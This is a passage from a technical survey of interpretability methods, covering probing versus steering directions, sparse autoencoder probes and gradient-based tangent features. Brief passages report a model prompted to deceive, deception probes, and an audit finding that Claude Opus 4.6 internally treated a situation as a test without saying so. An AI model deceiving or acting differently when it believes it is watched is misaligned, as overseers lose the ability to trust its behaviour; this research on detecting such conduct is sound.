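The strength of the penalty on logistic regression's weights has a large effect on the direction. With a very strong penalty, the weights stay close to zero, every text gets nearly the same predicted probability, and the weights point along the mean difference. With a very weak penalty and fewer examples than dimensions, the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the closest texts of the two groups. Two papers that both use logistic regression may therefore get quite different directions.

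| Method | What it optimises | When it matches another method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Gap between average scores | Equals the Fisher discriminant if activations vary equally in all directions within each group |
| PCA of paired differences | Variance of the differences | Approaches the mean difference if the concept is the largest source of variation and the signs are mixed |
| Fisher discriminant | Gap relative to within-group spread | Equals logistic regression given unlimited data and normal groups with the same covariance |
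| Logistic regression | Probability of the labels, minus a penalty | Approaches the mean difference under a very strong penalty |

Many researchers standardise the activations first, as Bajwa and Poesio did for logistic regression. A strong penalty then gives the mean difference of the standardised activations. In the original coordinates, this is the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance, a rough Fisher discriminant that ignores correlations.

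### Why the covariance must be regularised

The Fisher discriminant requires inverting $S$, which is rarely possible with real data. Sadeghi and Becker estimated their sentiment directions from 1,000 reviews, but an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. Once each group's average is subtracted from its activations, 1,000 reviews can vary in at most 998 independent directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero along at least 3,098 others. If the group averages differ along one of those, the groups look perfectly separated, though the difference may only reflect which reviews were sampled.

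The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction:

$$w_\lambda = (S + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \Delta\mu ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Along a direction in which the within-class variance is $e$, this multiplies the mean difference by $1/(e + \lambda)$. Directions with a variance far above $\lambda$ shrink much as they do in the Fisher discriminant. Directions with a variance far below $\lambda$ all get about the same weight, so the ones with an estimated variance of zero can't dominate.

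The formula describes a family of directions. $w_\lambda$ turns towards the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the Fisher discriminant if $S$ is invertible. Otherwise, it approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the observed within-group variation.

Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the worked example, $\tau$ is 2.125, and setting $\lambda = \tau$ gives an AUROC of about 0.86, between 0.75 for the mean difference and 0.93 for the Fisher discriminant. Regularising lowers the AUROC in this example because the example assumes that we know $S$ exactly.

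### Filters and patterns

*On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) distinguishes filters from patterns, which helps explain why a good probe may steer badly. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from measurements, and a pattern is how the measurements change when the signal changes.

For example, suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus some background noise with variance 1. A second coordinate contains the same background noise and nothing about the concept. Each also has a little noise of its own, with variance 0.1. Then

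$$\Delta\mu = (1, 0), \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}\Delta\mu \propto (1.1, -1) .$$

The Fisher discriminant subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel their shared noise, which raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.95. Its large negative weight on the second coordinate helps read the concept, even though the two groups don't differ on that coordinate. Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the activations gives the matching pattern, up to scale. Here that pattern is (1, 0), and Sadeghi and Becker show that the Fisher discriminant's pattern is always the mean difference.

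Adding the filter to an activation would lower the second coordinate almost as much as it raised the first. If the model uses the second coordinate for something unrelated, much of the change would be a side effect. This is a reason to steer along the mean difference, but it doesn't prove that doing so is better, because the model may not use all of the difference between the groups to produce its output.

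### Sadeghi and Becker's test of probing against steering

Sadeghi and Becker tested this by measuring probing and steering with directions from the family $w_\lambda$, at 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$, and with the mean difference. Their main experiment covered truthfulness and sentiment in the three models from their layer comparison (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), at a depth of about 0.44. They computed the directions on about half of the TruthfulQA questions and half of 2,000 Yelp reviews, and tested them on the rest.

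For truthfulness, they again measured steering by the margin between the correct answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift in the odds of eight positive next words against eight negative ones.

A harder push usually has a larger effect, so a direction could look better just because it disturbs the model more. To rule this out, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push, on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They fixed it at the divergence that the mean difference produced with a push of a tenth of the activation's length, or a hundredth in Gemma, whose activations are far longer.

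The table gives the ranges of $\lambda$ within one standard error of the best result. The last column is the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Probes best at | Steers best at | Effect at $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 |
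| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 |

In all six cases, the best steering direction differed from the best probe and was closer to the mean difference. The most striking case is Gemma, where the mean difference barely detects truthfulness (AUROC 0.596), yet adding it still makes the model favour true answers.

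The split between probing and steering largely persisted when Sadeghi and Becker changed the set-up. Across ten layers per model, it appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was a very early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The split also remained when the probe and the steering test used matching texts. When they rotated activations towards the direction instead of adding it, the split remained in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

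A simple model accounts for much of this. It assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. Directions near the probing end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the side-effect budget allowed pushes along them to be just 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, too little to make up for their poor alignment. The model correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six cases. It underestimated the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so other parts of the push must matter there.

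The split was weaker for a third concept, "unknown", which Sadeghi and Becker tested on real answers to trivia questions. They pushed each model towards admitting ignorance and measured the share of uncertain wrong answers that became "I don't know". The mean difference raised that share by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The best probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly worse only in Llama.

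### Limits for intermediate directions

For sentiment, the best steering directions lay between the best probe and the mean difference, which suggests that a carefully chosen $\lambda$ could beat both. To test this, Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that the $\lambda$ that did best on one held-out half of the data had to beat the mean difference by at least 10 per cent on the other half, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

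Sentiment passed in all three models, with gains of 27 to 56 per cent. Truthfulness failed in all three, although it came close in Qwen, at 9.6 per cent. But much of the apparent advantage for sentiment came from a mismatch between texts. The sentiment directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts used only 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56 to 31 per cent in Qwen.

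Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma, where an intermediate direction now had 1.87 times the effect of the mean difference. This is mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 after the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. The result also depended on the layer. Intermediate directions passed the truthfulness test at some layers of every model, including most of the later layers in Qwen, where the mean difference had little effect.

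Intermediate directions also worked better with rotation for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, but the comparison was uneven. A gate controlled how far each activation was rotated, and for intermediate directions it allowed more rotation on the test texts than on the neutral sentences used to set the budget.

The mean difference is therefore the sensible starting point for steering. An intermediate $\lambda$ is worth trying if there is separate data for choosing it, ideally with the same prompts the steered model will see in use. These experiments cover only the closed-form family, so they don't directly measure how well a trained logistic probe steers.

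### When logistic regression and the mean difference agree

Studies from 2026 disagree widely about how similar the logistic regression and mean-difference directions are. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) found that they aligned closely at every layer, for both honesty and compassion. The study used Llama-3.3-70B and 50 contrasting pairs of responses per trait, with activations averaged over the response tokens. The activations for the two groups of responses formed clearly separate clusters. Steering with the logistic direction substantially restored honesty in a model whose system prompt told it to deceive. Logistic regression can therefore work for steering, and it should do well when its direction is close to the mean difference.

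In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found almost no similarity between directions computed by different methods. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON and a user asking for plain text, and predicted which one the model would follow. The mean-difference direction had an average absolute cosine of 0.069 with the logistic regression direction and 0.022 with a covariance-corrected direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01.

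Differences between the two data sets probably explain much of this. Herbster and colleagues compared responses to matched scenarios, so most of what remained after averaging was the trait itself. Balp-Straffon and colleagues mixed 41 kinds of conflict. The kind of conflict, the direction of the assignment and the style of the prompts alone predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The mean difference reached 0.81, so it may have picked up little beyond these three factors. Logistic regression reached 0.92 and the covariance-corrected direction reached 0.97.

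Steering along that covariance-corrected direction also worked poorly. On four of the conflicts, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2 per cent of its coherent responses without steering and 15.6 per cent with it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues had regularised the direction with a constant of $10^{-6}$. Since Llama's average variance is about 0.01, this would be roughly $0.0001\tau$, far below the range in which Sadeghi and Becker found good steering. The best result, 53.0 per cent, came from training a separate logistic probe for each conflict and averaging the four directions. Averaging may help because it keeps what the conflicts share and cancels what is specific to each. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't steer with the mean difference, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it would have done better.

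The mean difference is usually more reproducible than logistic regression. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) describes a test that splits the topics in a data set into halves, computes a direction from each half, and compares the two directions. For English texts read at the last token, agreement between the halves was 0.858 for the mean difference and 0.516 for logistic regression in one model, and 0.877 and 0.676 in another. This is expected, because averages stabilize with far fewer examples than the covariances that influence a logistic probe. But the comparison used a single fixed penalty, and a stronger one would probably have made the logistic directions more stable. For Yoruba, neither method was reproducible in the first model, with agreement of 0.105 for the mean difference and −0.016 for logistic regression.

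For two of the three behaviours that Bajwa and Poesio tested, deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected best on new kinds of data and the mean difference steered best. They measured steering mainly by asking the model to judge a transcript while they pushed its activations, on a scale where 1 means the judgement moved by the full gap between the groups. On new high-stakes conversations, a push of twice the distance between the group averages scored 1.34 along the mean difference and 0.32 along the logistic direction. But steering hardly changed the text the model wrote, whose score rose at most from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

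The pattern reversed for sycophancy. The mean difference at the last token detected it best, while logistic regression with attention pooling steered it best. But Bajwa and Poesio steered only with mean differences averaged over the whole reply, never with the one at the last token. Averaging dilutes a signal that sits in the final answer, so pooling could account for the reversal.

Good separation can still help predict which behaviours can be steered reliably. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied mean-difference steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 data sets about assistants' behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples lay further apart along the steering direction, and for those where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. A researcher can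 check both properties before steering to judge whether a behaviour is a promising target. Choosing between two directions for the same behaviour still requires a steering test.

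## Are sparse autoencoder features better probe inputs than raw activations?

Methods for computing a concept's direction usually start from an activation's raw coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a longer list of coordinates. Only a few of these are non-zero for any one token, and ideally each stands for one concept, so a probe might need only a handful of them. In practice, probes on SAE features have rarely beaten strong probes on raw activations with access to the same tokens.

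### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature values $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each remaining $z_j$ is the strength of one feature (many papers say "latent"), and $d_j$ is the direction which that feature adds to the reconstruction. In the classic version, training minimises

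$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j |z_j| ,$$

where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps the features few and small. TopK SAEs drop the second term and simply keep the $k$ largest entries. JumpReLU SAEs zero every entry below a threshold. None of this uses concept labels.

The SAE that Tillman and Mossing trained for GPT-4o has about 512,000 features, with an average of 64 active per token. SAEs are usually given this many features because of superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes this, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can now understand most individual neurons directly. If this is correct, an SAE has fewer overlapping concepts to separate.

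### Why the features might help

The features can't add information to $h$, only make it easier to use, but there are reasons to expect this to help when training data are poor. A probe with 16 weights is less likely to overfit a small training set than one with thousands. It is also less able to memorise wrong labels. If the test texts differ from the training texts, a probe that uses only the concept's own feature should ignore anything else that correlated with the concept in training.

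Finding the right features is difficult because that step also relies on the labels. If none of an SAE's 16,384 features is related to the concept, and their averages vary roughly normally, the averages of about 44 features will still differ between the two classes by more than three standard errors.

### The test on 113 data sets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports the largest comparison, covering 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20, where the raw-activation probes worked best.

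They ran each text through the model, encoded the last token's activation, and ranked the SAE's features by

$$\left| \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{no}} \right| ,$$

the gap between the feature's average values in the two classes. They kept the top 16 or 128 and trained a logistic regression on them, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The competition was five methods on the raw activation: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

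Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options improves test AUROC when the practitioner picks whichever method does best on validation data. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach. Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have biased the comparison toward SAEs. The approach only works if the validation data resemble the test data, so for label noise and shifted texts they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

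| Regime | What they varied | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUROC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 per cent of labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
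| Shifted texts | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

An acknowledged weakness of the quiver method is that each extra SAE probe adds another chance of selecting a probe that fits the validation data by luck. But direct comparisons of the best SAE probe with the best baseline also favoured the baseline. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B found no advantage for SAEs with standard, scarce, imbalanced or noisy data, although a few individual tasks favoured them.

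The failure on shifted texts is the most surprising, since SAE features should be good at separating a concept from whatever happens to appear alongside it. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the test texts were in French. The feature responded to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Using another language model to rank features by relevance and discarding the irrelevant ones raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. So the main problem was that the relevant features were too narrow.

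*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. If there are no more concepts than coordinates and the concepts' directions are independent, a label that depends linearly on the concepts also depends linearly on the activation. With more concepts than coordinates, this is no longer guaranteed. The paper proposes sparse coding, which keeps a learned dictionary but searches for the best few entries for each input, whereas an SAE's encoder chooses them in a single pass. This would address the encoder's mistakes, but it wouldn't fix a dictionary whose only entry for "living room" is specific to English.

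One result weakly favours SAEs when data is very scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on one to ten real spam emails plus imitations written by a language model. SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many imitations as originals, while probes based on class averages got markedly worse. This shows how each kind of probe responds to synthetic data, but not which kind is best. Adding plentiful negative examples instead of balancing the classes gave a more dependable gain, raising AUROC for the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonest answers.

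### Label noise and weak labels

The label-noise result matters most for weak-to-strong training, where every label comes from a model that makes mistakes. Random mistakes weaken the signal without changing its direction on average. If the classes are equally common and a share $p$ of the labels flips at random, each labelled group contains a share $p$ of the other class, and the expected mean difference becomes

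$$(1 - 2p)\,\Delta\mu .$$

When 20 per cent of labels are wrong, the difference shrinks to 0.6 of its size, and estimating its direction equally well takes about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many examples as with correct labels. When 40 per cent are wrong, it takes about 25 times as many.

Kantamneni and colleagues flipped labels at random in this way and kept the test labels clean. Their SAE probe, which used 128 features from a dictionary of about 16,000, beat the raw-activation probe on many individual tasks but did worse on average. One likely reason is that wrong labels affect both which features the SAE probe keeps and what weights it learns. The researchers chose both methods in advance because they couldn't trust their validation scores, a problem that anyone with only weak labels also has.

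A weak supervisor's mistakes, however, are systematic. If it tends to mark long answers as correct, features that track length will differ consistently between the labelled classes, and the selection step will keep them no matter how much data there is. Flipping labels at random doesn't test how SAE probes handle this kind of error.

The closest thing to a test of patterned errors came about by accident in one of the 113 tasks, CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A single SAE feature, with an AUROC of 0.76, seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25 per cent. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority verdict more often than a 128-feature SAE probe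 did, and the SAE probe agreed with it much more often than logistic regression on raw activations did.

The single feature copied CoLA's labels less faithfully, but without a net gain in accuracy. Measured against the judges, all three classifiers had about the same overall accuracy as the labels themselves. The labels score 75 per cent overall and, by construction, zero on the disputed sentences. A classifier that gets 40 per cent of the disputed sentences right and still scores 75 per cent overall must get only 87 per cent of the others right. Doing better on the disputed sentences also need not mean robustness to bad labels, since a coin toss would get half of them right.

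The judges may also have been wrong about some of the "errors". They rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but grammatical. A feature that fires on unusual phrasing would match the judgments of people who mistake such phrasing for bad grammar.

### How pooling and baselines change the verdict

Several studies report an advantage for SAE features, and most of them pool over tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues discuss an Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues (2024), in which SAE probes slightly beat raw-activation probes on a bioweapons data set. That study max-pooled both kinds of input, taking the maximum of each SAE feature and each raw coordinate over all tokens. Max-pooled raw activations are a weak baseline.

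Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on a random subset of their tasks. When SAE probes and baselines both read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of tasks. Max-pooling the SAE features, while the baselines still read only the last token, raised the win rate to 19.6 per cent. The rate fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines also included an attention probe. The paper lists scores for 46 tasks, on which these rates would amount to one, nine and four wins, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

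In their hate-speech task, for example, the best SAE probe scored 0.788, compared with 0.722 for last-token logistic regression, but an attention probe on raw activations scored 0.812. Most of the SAE probe's apparent advantage came from reading more of the text than the last token.

Tillman and Mossing got more favourable results with GPT-4o. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token probes on raw activations for harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. The SAE probes typically used 1,000 features, but with plenty of data just 10 were competitive for harassment. They therefore recommend SAE probes when there isn't enough computation for prompted probing. Combining SAE probes with prompted probing brought little further improvement.

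Their baselines didn't include an attention probe, so the comparison changes both the features and the tokens the probes use. Results on film reviews suggest that the choice of tokens matters a lot. With few labels, max-pooled SAE features did worse than the last token's raw activation. An SAE probe at the last token was competitive if it used feature values from before the step that sets most of them to zero. The SAE probes also transferred less reliably. In two of four tests on a different language or conversation format, they did worse than raw last-token probes that had scored the same on texts like the training data.

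Pooling can't explain every disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the studies also differ in their models, features, classifiers and baselines. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens and then on chat data, so it may have suited their texts better. Another possible explanation was binarisation, which replaces each feature value with 1 or 0 depending on whether it passes a threshold. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found it helpful, but it made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

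### What an SAE loses or distorts

A probe trained on SAE features can't use information that the features fail to capture. In a forum comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated this loss by replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. Next-word prediction usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. SAEs have improved since then, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. SAEs with more active features per token did give better probes, as one would expect if sparsity discards useful information.

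In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described two further problems caused by how the features divide up concepts. The first is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, such as separate features for legal, medical and financial documents. A probe then needs all of them to detect documents in general.

Feature absorption leaves gaps in a broad feature. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "snake". Because "snake" starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the S direction into the "snake" feature and leaving the broad one off. The broad feature then fires on most words with S but misses "snake", and its behaviour on other words doesn't reveal the exception. Splitting and absorption may partly explain why AUROC rose on almost all 113 tasks as Kantamneni and colleagues gave the probe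 more features. But each extra feature makes the probe harder to interpret and reduces the simplicity that was supposed to help.

### Massive activations

Massive activations are a few enormous values that many models produce at certain tokens, often the first. They can make a single direction account for nearly all the variance in a layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this makes the usual quality score, the share of variance explained, misleading. If 99 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, an SAE that reproduces this direction perfectly and misses 30 per cent of the remaining variance still explains 99.7 per cent of the total. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

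The dominant direction also affects which features look important. A TopK SAE can rebuild it from many different combinations of features, and which combination it uses varies between training runs. Removing one feature from the combination unbalances the rest and damages the model's predictions, so these features rank among the most important. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recur across runs rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent.

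The fix makes little difference for probing. Delisle and Tan trained probes for sentiment, news topic and emotion on eight models, averaging each input over up to 64 tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over four data sets, as a range across models.

| Probe input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole raw activation | 79.2–86.4% |
| 100 selected SAE features | 77.8–83.9% |
| 20 selected SAE features | 73.7–80.5% |
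| 1 selected SAE feature | 55.6–62.7% |
| 20 random SAE features | 45.5–48.3% |
| Dominant direction alone | 38.2–39.8% |

With 20 features, the fix changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. This is because the dominant direction holds almost nothing that these tasks need, as can be seen by comparing the last row with random guessing, which would score about 35 per cent. The raw activation beat 100 SAE features in all eight models, by 1.0 to 4.2 points. The SAEs were small and trained on only five million tokens, so larger ones might narrow the gap. Pooling again had a bigger effect. With 20 features, reading only the last token lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 points.

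### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Supporters of SAEs can reply that detecting known concepts is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect that the concept matters. An SAE produces its features without labels, and researchers can look through them for concepts they didn't expect. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson call SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduce a version that averages over whole conversational turns.

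Kantamneni and colleagues found some evidence that sparse autoencoder features can help reveal flaws in data sets. In a data set of human and AI-written texts, the feature that best separated the classes fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But an ordinary probe on raw activations could have revealed the same flaw. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression on raw activations also flagged doubtful labels in another data set, CoLA.

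These checks weaken the case for SAEs less than they seem to. In both cases the SAE came first, so the researchers already knew what to look for when they tried the alternative. Both data sets came with labels, so neither case tests whether an SAE can reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues grant that SAEs have a practical advantage because public libraries of described features already exist, and that an SAE can separate several influences that a single probe would merge.

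However, the descriptions need checking. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Massive activations make this problem worse among the most important features. In one of Delisle and Tan's tests on GPT-2, a language model used descriptions of the top 100 features to predict where those features would fire, and its AUROC was 0.47, slightly below chance. After the fix, it rose to 0.73, but scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

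A newer approach describes an activation in words instead of as a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked such findings with independent methods.

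Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain networks completely towards safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

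## What do gradient-based representations capture that activations miss?

Activations record what a network computed for a text, but not how much each part of that computation affects the output or what further training would change. Gradients contain both kinds of information. The gradient of an output with respect to the weights lists, for every weight, how fast the output would change if that weight alone increased slightly. These values are the text's tangent features, and a researcher can use them as the representation $h(x)$.

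Tangent features also provide a fixed $h$ for studying full fine-tuning. A researcher can compute them once, before training starts, and ask what a linear model could learn from them.

### Fine-tuning as linear regression

Let $\theta$ be all the network's weights in one long vector, and $\theta_0$ their values after pretraining. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a single output, such as the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If the weights stay close to $\theta_0$, a first-order expansion gives

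$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \phi(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The first term is the pretrained model's output, which is already known. The second is a linear head on the tangent features $\phi(x)$, whose weights are the changes that training makes to the network's parameters. So fine-tuning in small steps is linear regression on $\phi(x)$. The regression weights start at zero, and the target is the pretrained model's error, $y - f(x;\theta_0)$.

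A network with only two weights, $f = a \times b \times x$, has output 6 and tangent features $(b, a) = (3, 2)$ when $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $x = 1$. If both weights increase by 0.1, the linear approximation based on these features gives 6.5, close to the true output of 6.51. If both increase by 1, the approximation gives 11, but the true output is 12 and the gradient is now $(4, 3)$. Large weight changes therefore make the linear approximation less accurate and also change the features themselves.

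One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes the output for any text $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\, K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') .$$

The table of similarities $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), called "empirical" when it comes from an actual trained network. Each training example changes the prediction for $x$ in proportion to the example's error and its similarity to $x$. As long as the features stay fixed, the kernel, the labels and the pretrained outputs determine the result of training, so researchers can calculate it with kernel regression instead of fine-tuning.

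### What the kernel compares

The kernel is a sum of blocks, one for each weight matrix. The output layer's block is familiar. If $f = w \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the last layer's activation, the derivative with respect to $w$ is just $h(x)$, so the block is

$$K_{\text{out}}(x,x') = h(x)\cdot h(x') .$$

For the last layer's weights, the gradient kernel is the ordinary kernel of last-layer activations. Training only this layer is the same as training a linear probe, so anything gradients capture beyond those activations must come from the inner layers.

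Suppose an inner matrix $W$ receives the activation $a_t$ at token $t$ and returns $W a_t$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the output with respect to that result, which backpropagation computes by working backwards from the output. The gradient for the whole matrix is $\sum_t g_t a_t^\top$. Taking the inner product of two such matrices gives

$$K_W(x,x') = \sum_{t}\sum_{s} \,(a_t \cdot a'_s)\,(g_t \cdot g'_s),$$

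where the primes mark the second text. Every pair of tokens contributes the similarity of their activations times the similarity of their backpropagated gradients. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, derives the case in which only the final token matters, and the sum over pairs follows by the same steps.

For example, take two one-token texts with activations (1, 2) and (2, 1). Their inner product is 4 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, so a kernel of these activations treats them as close. Now let $W$ feed two neurons that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, and let the output be the sum of the two neurons. With

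$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the first text activates only the first neuron and the second text only the second. The gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal, so the contribution to the kernel is $4 \times 0 = 0$. A small training step on the first text changes only the weights of the first neuron, which is off for the second text. If the gradients had been (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the contribution would have been −4, and raising the output for one text would have lowered it for the other.

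In this case, activations read just after the neurons would also have distinguished the texts. But activations alone can't show how much the output depends on them. If the output didn't depend on the second neuron, the second text's gradient at $W$ would be zero, however active that neuron was.

In the inner layers, gradients weight each layer and token by its effect on the output, whereas an activation map weights them by whatever normalisation the researcher chose. An activation map compares two texts at matching layers and positions, while the tangent kernel compares every token of one text with every token of the other, so similar content can count even when it appears in different places. The kernel also needs no separate pooling rule, because $\phi(x)$ has one entry per weight whatever the length of the text.

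### Does real fine-tuning follow the kernel?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) ran the main early test on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to know why fine-tuning a model with over a hundred million weights on a few dozen examples doesn't cause severe overfitting. They used RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in blanks in text, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. This table compares accuracy on eight of the tasks with 64 examples per label, averaged over five training sets.

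| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Entailment from questions (QNLI) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Question type (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

On 10 of the 14 tasks, kernel regression came within 10 per cent of fine-tuning at both training sizes. This shows that the tangent features are good enough for those tasks, but not that fine-tuning used them the same way. Malladi and colleagues therefore also tested whether the first-order expansion, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement, and measured how much the kernel had changed. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests. The researchers chose the thresholds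 by hand, and a kernel whose entries had all doubled would have passed the limit on kernel change.

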